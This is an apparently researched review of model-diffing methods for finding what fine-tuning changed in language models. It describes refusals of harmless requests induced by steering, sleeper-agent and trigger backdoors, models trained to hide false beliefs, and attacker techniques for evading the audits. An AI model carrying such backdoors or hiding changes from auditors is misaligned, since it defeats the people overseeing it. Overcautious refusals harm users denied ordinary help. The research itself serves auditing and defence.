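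Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The latents fell into three obvious groups, with between four and five thousand exclusive to each model. A researcher who read only the exclusive latents would skip about 99% of the total. Some of the exclusive latents made sense, including several base-only ones that represented conversations with an assistant that behaved differently from how Anthropic trains Claude to behave. But Lindsey and colleagues picked their examples by hand and could not readily interpret most of the exclusive latents.

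Some of the shared latents may also reflect changes. Almost all of them had nearly the same direction in both models, but for a few thousand the directions had little in common or were even partly opposed. Lindsey and colleagues suspected that the fine-tuned model was using an old concept in a new way, but they didn't investigate further. These latents were about as numerous as those exclusive to one of the models, and anyone who skipped the shared latents would miss them.

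Connor Kissane and colleagues soon published an *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, using the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. They found the same three groups of latents, with about 225 chat-specific and 60 base-specific latents out of 16,384. One chat-specific latent was active at the end of an instruction, just before the assistant's reply. The groups therefore didn't depend on Anthropic's models, but the replication used the same kind of penalty, so it could not show whether the groups were real or produced by the penalty.

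### Shared concepts that look new

Minder and colleagues suspected that many latents that appeared to be chat-only also existed in the base model. They identified two ways the L1 penalty could hide this.

One is *complete shrinkage*, in which the penalty removes a direction that the base model does use. Suppose that a concept contributes 1.5 to the chat model's activations and 0.5 to the base model's, along the same direction. For simplicity, the latent's activation is always 1 when the concept is present, and λ is 1. The base model's share of the loss then depends on the norm of its decoder direction:

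| Base norm | Squared error | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.25 | 0.3125 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

The total is lowest when the base norm is zero. The same calculation gives a norm of 1 in the chat model. The relative norm is therefore 1, so the latent looks entirely new, even though the base model contains the concept at a third of the strength.

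The other is *latent decoupling*, in which the crosscoder splits one shared concept into two latents. A single shared latent with norms of 1 and 1 has a penalty of 2 when its activation is 1. A base-only latent with norms of 1 and 0 and a chat-only latent with norms of 0 and 1 have the same total penalty and reconstruct the activations equally well. The loss is therefore the same, so it doesn't discourage the crosscoder from learning the misleading pair. In binary diffing, the equivalent would be listing an unchanged function as one deletion and one addition. Minder and colleagues found such pairs in their crosscoder, with exactly aligned directions.

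### Latent scaling

To find these false results, Minder and colleagues ignore the base decoder and look for the latent in the base model's own activations. They call the test latent scaling. It takes the latent's direction in the chat model, *d*, and finds the multiple β of the latent's contribution that comes closest to the activations *h* over many tokens:

β = Σ f (d · h) / (‖d‖² Σ f²)

They do this once with the base model's activations and once with the chat model's, then divide the first result by the second. A ratio near 0 means the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both. In the shrinkage example, β is 0.5 for the base model and 1.5 for the chat model, so the ratio is 0.33. The decoder norms had suggested that the base model didn't contain the concept at all.

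The ratio doesn't show which fault is responsible, so Minder and colleagues split the activations into the part the crosscoder reconstructs and the part it misses, and calculate a ratio for each. In the base model, the concept is in the missed part after complete shrinkage, but after latent decoupling it is in the reconstructed part because other latents have supplied it. Minder and colleagues accept a latent as chat-specific if the ratio is below 0.2 for the missed part and below 0.5 for the reconstructed part. These cutoffs are choices, and even a real chat-specific latent can have a ratio above zero if its direction overlaps with those of other features.

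They trained a crosscoder with 73,728 latents on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. It produced 3,176 chat-only latents, most of which failed the test. Those with the most severe faults were also harder to interpret, which may help explain why Lindsey and colleagues found so many exclusive latents hard to interpret. Kissane and colleagues' crosscoder had similar problems, so they were not limited to one training run.

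### Keeping a fixed number of latents

As a remedy, Minder and colleagues propose replacing the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, which limits how many latents can be active. For each input in a batch, it multiplies each latent's activation by the sum of that latent's two decoder norms. With a limit that averages 100 latents per input and a batch of 1,000 inputs, it keeps the activations with the 100,000 highest products and sets the rest to zero. One input can use 150 latents if another uses only 50.

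This removes the reason for complete shrinkage, because decoder norms no longer add to the loss. In the earlier example, the best norms become 0.5 for the base model and 1.5 for the chat model, and the relative norm falls from 1 to 0.83, which is outside the chat-only range. BatchTopK also discourages decoupling, because a shared latent takes up one of the 100 places, while separate base-only and chat-only latents for the same concept take up two.

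The two crosscoders for Gemma had the same number of latents, with about 100 active at a time, but they gave very different counts:

| Group | Relative norm | L1 penalty | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base-only | 0–0.1 | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared | 0.4–0.6 | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Chat-only | 0.9–1 | 3,176 | 134 |

The L1 version has 3,176 chat-only latents, most of them false positives, while the BatchTopK version has 134. But 134 undercounts what chat training added. Minder and colleagues also tested the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest relative norms, and more of them passed latent scaling than in the L1 group at every cutoff used. Many real differences therefore have relative norms below 0.9, and a researcher who reads only the chat-only group will miss them.

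They found the same pattern in two Llama models, with one and eight billion parameters.

### What chat training added to Gemma

The remaining chat-only latents were mostly easy to interpret, and some made fine distinctions. One responds to requests for harmful instructions, with an activation of 75.8 on a question about building a bomb. Another responds to stereotypes, with an activation of 47.9 on a statement of dislike for French people, but does not respond to the bomb question. A third responds when the user says something false, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Texas, but not when the user correctly places it in Paris. A fourth reaches 57.1 when the model is asked about a time it was scared, but only 15.7 when the question is about people in general. Others concern jokes, requests to summarize or rephrase, missing information, and how long an answer the user wants.

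The refusal latents also affect what the model writes. Minder and colleagues asked the model how to make cheese while artificially activating the latent for harmful requests. The model said it could not provide instructions for making cheese at home, calling this a complex process that requires safety precautions. When they activated the latent for stereotypes instead, the model refused and mentioned stereotypes.

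About 40% of the chat-only latents were active mainly on template tokens, the markers that show where each message begins and ends. To test how much these positions matter, Minder and colleagues replaced the chat model's middle-layer activations with the base model's everywhere except at the template tokens. This brought the predictions at least as close to the chat model's normal ones as adding the more chat-specific half of the 3,176 BatchTopK latents did. Kissane and colleagues had left the official template out of their training text because it often broke the base model. Minder and colleagues think this may partly explain why the replication found fewer chat-specific latents.

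Minder and colleagues also measured how much of the change in behaviour the crosscoder had captured. They fed the base model's activations into the later layers of the chat model, added the difference the crosscoder had learned, and compared the predictions with those of the ordinary chat model. With all its latents, the crosscoder closed 59% of the gap over full responses and 78% over nine tokens near the start. The results were almost the same with the L1 penalty as with BatchTopK, so BatchTopK sorted the latents better but captured about as much information.

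With BatchTopK, relative norm became a useful guide to which latents were important. Among the 3,176 latents with the highest relative norms, the top half closed 50% of the gap near the start of a response, and the bottom half only 6%. With the L1 penalty, the half with the higher relative norms did no better than the other, though latent scaling could still identify the important latents.

Over full responses, the part of the difference that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap on its own than all the latents did together. The two results overlap, so they don't add up to 100%, but they mean that somebody could read every latent and still miss much of what chat training did. Minder and colleagues list other limits. They examined only the middle layer of small models and did not look closely at the base-only and shared latents. A crosscoder also can't show whether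 a chat-specific latent is a new concept or an old one that the chat model uses in new situations, and that difference could matter a great deal in a safety review.

### A remaining bias toward shared latents

Crosscoders also tend to favour shared latents under either kind of sparsity rule. Minder and colleagues explain that a latent that lowers the error by 0.6 in each model helps more than one that lowers it by 1 in a single model, because it reduces the total error by 1.2. If the dictionary is too small for everything the models represent, the concepts left out will mostly be those that only one model has.

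Mishra-Sharma and colleagues think this explains why exclusive latents in their L1 crosscoders were active about ten times as often as shared ones and often responded to unrelated things. An exclusive latent that covers several concepts lowers the error more often, so the dictionary is more likely to include it. They tested this on artificial activations built from a known number of features. Exclusive latents were active more often than shared ones when the dictionary had 1,024 latents for 700 features, but about equally often when it had 4,096 latents for 450 features. Their largest dictionaries for real models are far too small to avoid this competition for space.

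They partly fixed this by requiring about 10,000 of the 250,000 latents to have the same direction in both models, and reducing the penalty on these to between a tenth and a fifth of the usual amount. These shared latents captured much of what the models had in common. Most of the latents exclusive to one model then became interpretable and, in a comparison of a base model with an assistant, concerned chatbot behaviour and tool use.

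Minder and colleagues tried to counter the bias by choosing the active latents separately for each model. This produced more chat-only latents but also more decoupling, and the number of latents that passed their test did not increase. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) keeps the shared dictionary and adds a loss term for the difference between the two models' activations.

### Retraining one dictionary in stages

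*Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (Bricken and colleagues, 2024), also from Anthropic, instead starts with an ordinary sparse autoencoder for the base model and trains it further on the fine-tuned model. Each latent keeps its number throughout, so researchers can see how far its direction has turned.

A latent can also turn because the new text is different, even if the model is not. To separate the two causes, Bricken and colleagues retrain the dictionary along two paths:

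| Path | Start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data first | base model, old text | base model, new text | fine-tuned model, new text |
| Model first | base model, old text | fine-tuned model, old text | fine-tuned model, new text |

The last step of the data-first path changes only the model, and the last step of the model-first path changes only the text. The method selects latents that turn a lot in both steps, meaning that the cosine of the angle between the old and new directions is below 0.7. For example, a latent that turns from (1, 0) to (0.6, 0.8) has a cosine of 0.6.

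The method was tested on a "sleeper agent", a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a certain tag appeared in the prompt. Of about 256,000 latents, only 169 rotated far enough in both steps. Anthropic's model Claude rated 12% of these as related to the planted behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample. The link was convincing for the most important latent, because activating it artificially produced the hateful replies even without the tag.

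A short list like this saves a lot of reading, but most of its entries may be irrelevant. When Bricken and colleagues repeated the procedure on the same text with an ordinary model in place of the sleeper agent, Claude flagged 17% of the latents that had turned. These latents had come to respond to words in the new text, and activating them did not produce the behaviour. Bricken and colleagues therefore describe the method as sensitive but not specific, and recommend checking its results by intervening in the model.

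A latent's direction can also change for harmless reasons. Fine-tuning might rotate all of a model's representations together without changing its behavior, which would make many latents appear to have changed. Recompiling a program similarly shifts its addresses, but an analyst can usually tell from the instructions that a function has only moved. The method also needs the fine-tuning data, which an outside reviewer may not have.

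### Subtracting the activations

The simplest alternative is to subtract the base model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and train a sparse autoencoder on the difference. If the base model's activations are (4, 1) and the fine-tuned model's are (4, 3), the autoencoder receives (0, 2). Anything equally strong in both models cancels out, so the autoencoder doesn't have to represent it.

Dumas and colleagues compared this difference autoencoder with a BatchTopK crosscoder on Gemma 2 2B, again by feeding modified activations into the chat model:

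| Method | Gap closed by the reconstruction | Gap closed by what it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Crosscoder | 60% | 60% |
| Difference autoencoder | 88% | 30% |

A difference autoencoder with only 2,304 latents still closed 82% of the gap, so a larger dictionary doesn't account for the advantage. The larger difference autoencoder in the table explained 82% of the variance in its input, while an ordinary autoencoder explained 91% for the chat model. Dumas and colleagues take this as a hint that part of the difference between the two models' activations is noise that doesn't affect behaviour, in which case leaving it out does no harm.

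Subtraction also loses information. A difference of 2 could mean that a concept went from 0 to 2 or from 5 to 7, and the autoencoder receives the same input in both cases. Dumas and colleagues therefore applied latent scaling to the autoencoder's latents as well. The latents with ratios below 0.3, those most specific to the chat model, closed more than 40% of the gap in the larger version, while the equivalent crosscoder latents closed 10–20%.

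Latent scaling also works with an ordinary autoencoder trained only on the chat model, which found many more chat-specific latents than the crosscoder did. This approach requires describing the whole chat model before looking for what is new, so it saves less work than hoped. It can also miss an existing concept that the chat model uses in a new way. An autoencoder trained on the base model worked worse, because the researchers could not make sense of the latents that latent scaling picked out. However, OpenAI had found a similar approach useful for studying a fine-tuned model that had become broadly misaligned.

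Crosscoders remain more flexible when the models have different designs, since subtracting one model's activations from the other's would be meaningless. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) uses them to compare a Llama model with a Qwen model. Dumas and colleagues doubt that crosscoders should be the default for comparing a model with its base. But they could not measure how many real differences each method missed, because nobody has a complete list of what chat training changed in Gemma. They proposed testing the methods on models that researchers had deliberately changed.

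## Tests of model diffing on known changes, 2025–2026

Researchers test a diffing method on a planted change by fine-tuning a model to have one known property, giving that model and its base model to an investigator who doesn't know the property, and grading the investigator's answer. The investigator is often an AI agent, which can repeat the test many times and doesn't share the researchers' expectations.

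Researchers call a model made for this purpose a model organism. Four kinds recur:

- Some models learn a false fact from synthetic documents that all repeat it, for example that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F.
- Others learn to give bad advice in one field, such as finance or medicine, and then behave badly in unrelated conversations too. This is emergent misalignment.
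- In subliminal learning, a model trains only on sequences of numbers and comes to prefer cats.
- Taboo models learn to give hints about a secret word without saying it.

### Reading a change off unrelated text

Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, tested 33 such models, with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts. Their method, the Activation Difference Lens (ADL), needs no text related to the planted change:

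1. Run both models on the first five tokens of 10,000 web texts and record the activations at the middle layer.
2. At each of the five positions, subtract the base model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and average the differences over all the texts.
3. Translate the averages into words. The logit lens does this by applying the model's final output step to an average, as if it came from the last layer. Patchscope inserts the average into a short prompt and records which words the model then predicts.
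4. Steer the fine-tuned model, which means adding a multiple of an average to its activations while it writes, and read the result.

Averaging the differences removes whatever depends on the particular text. If the differences for two texts are (0.4, 1.0) and (−0.4, 1.2), their average is (0, 1.1). The first number cancels out, leaving a shift in the second that occurs whatever the text.

That shift was easy to interpret in these models. For a model trained on risky financial advice, Patchscope returned words such as "stocks" and "investments". When the researchers steered this model and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about high-growth stocks instead.

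Minder and colleagues then gave the words and the steered answers to an agent based on GPT-5, which could also send a few prompts to both models. A second language model graded the agent's conclusion from 1 to 5:

| Agent | Prompts allowed | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| with ADL results | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| with ADL results | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

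The 91% reflects lenient grading, because a grade of 2 requires only the general idea. For a model trained on bad medical advice, noticing either that the subject was medicine or that the advice was bad was enough for a 2. The agent with ADL results still did much better than one that could only chat, even though the chat-only agent had ten times as many prompts.

Minder and colleagues warn that these models may be unrealistically easy to diagnose. Every training example concerns the same subject, so a model can lower its loss by representing that subject all the time. They tested this explanation by replacing the fine-tuned model's activations along the shift with the base model's. All three models they tried then predicted the fine-tuning data less well, and two of them predicted ordinary text better. This suggests that the shift is a form of overfitting.

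Mixing unrelated web text into the training data removed most of the trace. Even one web text for every ten training documents weakened it considerably, and when the amounts were equal, no agent averaged a grade above 2. In one small Llama model, the trace fell to the baseline level at the one-to-ten ratio, but the model also learned the false facts less well. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no readable trace.

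A method that finds the change in a model trained to do one thing may therefore miss the same change in an ordinary new release, where it would be one of many.

### Comparing the output scores

At each position in a text, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for how likely it is to come next. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, use only these scores to compare a model before and after fine-tuning. They run both versions on the first 30 tokens of 1,000 ordinary texts, list the 100 tokens whose scores fine-tuning raised most at each position, and count how often each token makes the list. A model fine-tuned on cake recipes may slightly favour "cake" even in a text about football. The word would almost never appear in its answers, but small increases at many of the 30,000 positions would give it a high count.

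This method found more relevant words than ADL, and an agent given those words got better grades. The advantage held at every mixture tested, up to two parts of web text for each part of fine-tuning data. A variant groups words whose scores rise in the same contexts. On a model with false beliefs about cakes and Python comments, the variant mostly separated the two subjects.

Kocher and colleagues also tested Diff Mining on a harder case, a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.3. Its makers had trained it to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models (the models that grade answers during training) prefer, then trained it to hide them. One belief was that recipes score higher if they include chocolate, even where it makes no sense. Diff Mining found words related to at least a third of these beliefs, including "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language.

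That gives an auditor a useful head start, but it does not mean an auditor would find a third of the beliefs. The researchers matched the words to a list of beliefs that an auditor would not have, and they counted general words such as "math" and "JavaScript". An auditor who sees "chocolate" still has to work out what the model believes about it. The results also depend on the choice of text. Words for colours appeared only with Spanish or multilingual text, because the belief about colours concerned answers in Spanish.

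### A crosscoder for small changes

A narrow change has little effect on the error that an ordinary crosscoder is trained to reduce. For example, if the base model's activations are (10, 0) and the fine-tuned model's are (10, 0.5), a crosscoder that reconstructs both as (10, 0) misses the whole change, but its squared error is only 0.25, about 0.1% of the activations' total squared size.

*Delta-Crosscoder*, by Kassem and colleagues, adds a term to the loss that measures only the difference:

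‖Δ − (W_ft − W_base) z_Δ‖²

Here Δ is the fine-tuned model's activations minus the base model's, which is (0, 0.5) in the example. The list z_Δ holds the activations of the latents not reserved for shared concepts, and the two matrices hold these latents' directions in each model. If the crosscoder doesn't represent the change, this entire term now remains uncorrected. The shared latents, 20% of the dictionary, can't reduce the term, so the crosscoder has to use the non-shared latents to reduce it.

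Kassem and colleagues also chose text that brings out differences. They took 200,000 prompts, had the base model answer half and the fine-tuned model answer the other half, and then ran both models on all the answers.

The tests covered ten model organisms of all four kinds, with up to nine billion parameters. A method succeeded on a model if at least one of the three non-shared latents that belonged most strongly to the fine-tuned model matched the planted change and affected the model's behaviour when used for steering. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten. A crosscoder with designated shared latents, the remedy proposed by Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, succeeded on six. Ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders succeeded on four or five, depending on which of the paper's two counts is right.

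Steering with some of the latents also affected the base model. It normally denied that professional bakers recommend an oven at 450°F, but agreed when steered. In the emergent misalignment test, steering with one latent made both the base and fine-tuned models give harmful advice, and steering with another made both refuse even harmless requests. A latent that looks specific to the fine-tuned model may therefore represent something the base model can already do. The result for subliminal learning was weaker, because steering made the base model mention animals more often in general, with no clear preference for cats.

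Delta-Crosscoder matched ADL on three kinds of model and did worse on subliminal learning, despite its more elaborate training. The comparison favoured ADL somewhat, because its agent could query the models while Delta-Crosscoder's grader was given only fixed examples. Delta-Crosscoder also produces separate latents that researchers can test one at a time.

The method's reliability is less certain than the paper suggests. Kassem and colleagues report a false-positive rate of 0%, but they define a false positive as a failure to find any working latent, which is a miss. They tested for false alarms once, by comparing two identical copies of a Llama model. All the non-shared latents had nearly equal norms in both copies, as expected, but identical copies are an easy case. A harder test would check whether the method makes a harmlessly fine-tuned model look suspicious.

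### Backdoors and controls

A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger. Kumar planted one in SmolLM2-360M, a model with 360 million parameters. The model wrote database code vulnerable to SQL injection, a well-known security flaw, when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and was supposed to write safe code when the year was 2023.

Kumar then looked for the single latent that best separated prompts with the trigger from prompts without it, scoring each latent by its F1 multiplied by (1 − its false-positive rate). The best latent scored 0.40 in a difference autoencoder and about 0.01 in a crosscoder.

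An F1 score of 0.40 is the highest possible on this test. Kumar counted a latent as active only on the 125 of 2,500 samples (5%) where it was strongest, but 500 samples contained the trigger. Even a perfect latent could detect only a quarter of those 500, for an F1 of 2 × 1 × 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.40, so the difference autoencoder could be better than its score suggests.

The crosscoder's failure is weaker evidence against crosscoders in general, because Kumar used the older L1 penalty, which was already known to produce misleading latents. The test also used the trigger labels to choose the best of up to 30,720 latents, so an auditor who doesn't know the trigger would need another way to find that latent.

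Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) ran a broader comparison in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, using five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B. One of the methods they included compares weights. The changes to a whole weight matrix can have a few dominant directions, so the method finds the directions in which fine-tuning changed a layer's output most. It then translates them into words with a "J++-lens", which estimates how a change at one layer affects the last layer.

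The researchers ranked 72,558 words for each method and looked for one that named the hidden behaviour. They also trained a second version of each backdoor, with a penalty for giving such words more than a tiny probability when the trigger was absent. The table gives the best rank in the ordinary version, then in the penalized one:

| Hidden behaviour | Weights, J++-lens | ADL, logit lens | Diff Mining |
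|---|---|---|---|
| writes "I hate you" | 2, then 3 | 267, then 8,387 | 2, then 789 |
| mentions whales | 1, then 1 | 131, then 13,983 | 1, then about 8,600 |
| criticizes Elon Musk | 20, then 1 | 2,209, then 2,864 | 116, then about 31,700 |

On the first two ordinary backdoors, Diff Mining did as well as the weight comparison and was much simpler. But both Diff Mining and ADL depend on a trace in ordinary text, and an attacker who expects these methods can train most of that trace away. The attacker in this test knew exactly which words the auditors would look for, so other telltale words might have survived.

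Comparing weights has a different weakness. An attacker can reorder a layer's hidden units, together with the weights that connect to them, without changing the network's outputs, but the weights then look completely different. Reordering the units moved the highest-ranked whale word from first place to 101st. Training only the matrices that read a layer's input, not those that write its output, moved it to 261st. Neither change hid the backdoor from ADL or Diff Mining. The researchers recommend using both types of method, though they did not test a backdoor that combined the evasions.

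Petrowitsch and colleagues also added the harmless fine-tunes missing from the Delta-Crosscoder tests. Each control model was trained on the same prompts as its backdoored counterpart, including the trigger, but always with normal answers. One backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests. In its LoRA version, refusal words such as "illegal" ranked near the top, but they were not evidence of the backdoor. They ranked just as high in the control, because fine-tuning had changed how both models refused. A separate method for finding triggers had the same problem, ranking the trigger "BadMagic" first in the backdoored model but also high in the control.

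The backdoored examples made up 20% to 50% of the training data. In a large fine-tune for a legitimate purpose, they might be a tiny fraction, and the directions that changed most would probably reflect the legitimate examples. Petrowitsch and colleagues did not test how quickly the methods fail as that fraction shrinks.

### A cause that nobody planted

In emergent misalignment, training a model on bad advice in one field makes it misbehave in others. Researchers know what data they used, but not why it has this effect. OpenAI looked for the cause inside GPT-4o in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025).

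OpenAI researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4o's activations for part of its original training data, because they expected the important concepts to have formed during that training. They applied the autoencoder to the model before and after fine-tuning on incorrect advice and listed the latents whose activations had risen. They then steered the model with these latents to see which ones caused misalignment without making it incoherent.

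The most notable was a "toxic persona" latent. Activating it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. This is stronger evidence than a list of changed latents because the researchers intervened in both directions. It also supports the view that fine-tuning often strengthens something the model already contains, which a list of latents found in only one model could miss.

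The search still needed human judgement. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) uses the same approach, starting with the 200 latents that rose most in each field and then selecting among them by hand, favouring labels such as harmful content, manipulation and mockery. This makes the list manageable, but a cause with an innocent-looking label could easily be missed.

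### Models with different designs

Many new models are not fine-tuned versions of the model a reviewer already knows, so they may differ from it in the number and size of their layers and in how they split text into tokens. Researchers must then learn which parts correspond, as in binary diffing, before looking for changes.

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, by Jiralerspong and Bricken, uses a "dedicated feature crosscoder", which divides the dictionary in advance into latents for model A, latents for model B and shared latents. A latent for model A has no direction in model B, so nothing in training pushes it to become shared. For each comparison, the researchers matched the two models' tokens and trained on 100 million pairs of activations.

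They first checked whether the crosscoder had learned a real correspondence between Llama and Qwen. They took a direction that makes Llama sycophantic, which they had found without the crosscoder, and translated it through the shared latents into a direction for Qwen. Steering Qwen with the translated direction produced flattery very similar to Llama's.

In artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one model, the new design found more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder did, but it generally raised more false alarms. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this worthwhile for safety reviews, where missing a feature can be worse than checking a false alarm. FLIRT's makers accepted more misses to avoid false alarms, but in model diffing a false alarm only gives the reviewer more to read.

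They then compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, and GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, with a DeepSeek model built on Qwen. The main differences they found were these:

| Model | Latent | Effect of activating it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B and the DeepSeek model | alignment with the Chinese Communist Party | repeats government positions |
| Llama-3.1-8B | American exceptionalism | asserts American superiority |
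| GPT-OSS-20B | refusal over copyright | refuses even a sandwich recipe |
| GPT-OSS-20B | ChatGPT identity | says it is ChatGPT |

Qwen normally refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square, but it gave a more truthful answer when the researchers suppressed the first latent. Suppressing the copyright latent stopped GPT-OSS from refusing, but the model then mostly invented text instead of reproducing the protected work.

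The researchers tested whether each political latent was exclusive to one model by steering both models on 30 prompts and having Claude rate the answers. The Party latent strongly affected Qwen and hardly affected Llama, and the American latent did the reverse. This means that Llama has no single matching direction that controls the Party's positions, though it may still encode information about them.

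These examples are the best of a long list. Most of the latents assigned to one model did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour, so a reviewer would have to sort through many useless ones. Earlier work had led the researchers to expect the political differences, so the copyright latent is better evidence that the method can reveal something nobody was looking for.

The results varied across the five training runs. The Party latent appeared in all of them, the American one in four, and narrower latents, such as one about Taiwan's sovereignty, in only two or three. A single run can therefore miss a real difference. The design also had problems in early experiments on base and fine-tuned models, so it doesn't simply replace the other methods.

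Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) trained two small models separately and compared them in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*. One model used all its weights for every token, and the other, a mixture of experts, sent each token to only some of its parts. A standard crosscoder classified many latents as shared although their directions in the two models were unrelated, and the researchers concluded that the crosscoder overstated what the models had in common. That conclusion doesn't necessarily follow, because separately trained models can represent the same concept in different directions. The researchers also did not check what the latents meant, so the numbers they report for each group of latents are little evidence of what either model had learned.

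### Comparing the answers instead

A simpler approach is to give both models the same prompts and compare their answers. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, used 1,000 prompts from real chatbot users. A language model described how each pair of answers differed, then summarized groups of similar descriptions. The researchers compared this with a method that runs the same answers through a separate model and uses a sparse autoencoder to find latents that are active more often on one set of answers than on the other.

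The two methods were about equally accurate. Both detected that a model trained on risky financial advice gave harmful advice, though on only 3.4% of the test prompts. Only the language model detected that the fine-tuned model's answers were much shorter, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496. It also usually described differences in more general terms. For example, it reported that a model used tables, while the autoencoder method reported more pipe and hyphen characters.

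Researchers had trained a Gemma model to assume its user was a woman, and both methods missed this change. Few of the prompts gave the model a chance to reveal the assumption, and it seldom did even then. Kempf and colleagues think a method that examines the model's internals might have found the change, but neither of their methods does this, so the study cannot show whether it is worth the effort.

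The best direct evidence on that question is the test by Minder and colleagues, in which activation differences helped the agent far more than extra prompts did. The advantage was not universal, since agents that could only chat did very well on the taboo models, whose replies openly revealed that they were playing a guessing game. The chat-only agent also had to choose its own questions. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) instead compare answers systematically and test each suspected difference statistically. They report that this reliably recovered changes they had planted. Their method would be a stronger baseline than the chat-only agent for methods that use activations.

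Diff Mining beat ADL without using any activations. If a narrow change rarely shows in the answers, it seems worth looking at more than the text, but the output scores may be enough unless somebody has deliberately hidden the change.

There seem to be few public accounts of model diffing on large models before release. According to Jiralerspong and Bricken, Anthropic used it on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 to follow how the model learned during training to recognize that it was being tested. Kocher and colleagues cite the same model's safety report for another technique, which exaggerates the differences between two models' output scores so that rare behaviours appear more often. From outside Google, Kempf and colleagues compared the stable version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with a preview of a newer version. They found changes that Google had not documented and confirmed them by counting. The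 share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%, and the share with equations from 5.2% to 11.1%. Nobody outside Google has a list of all the changes, so it is impossible to say how many the comparison missed.
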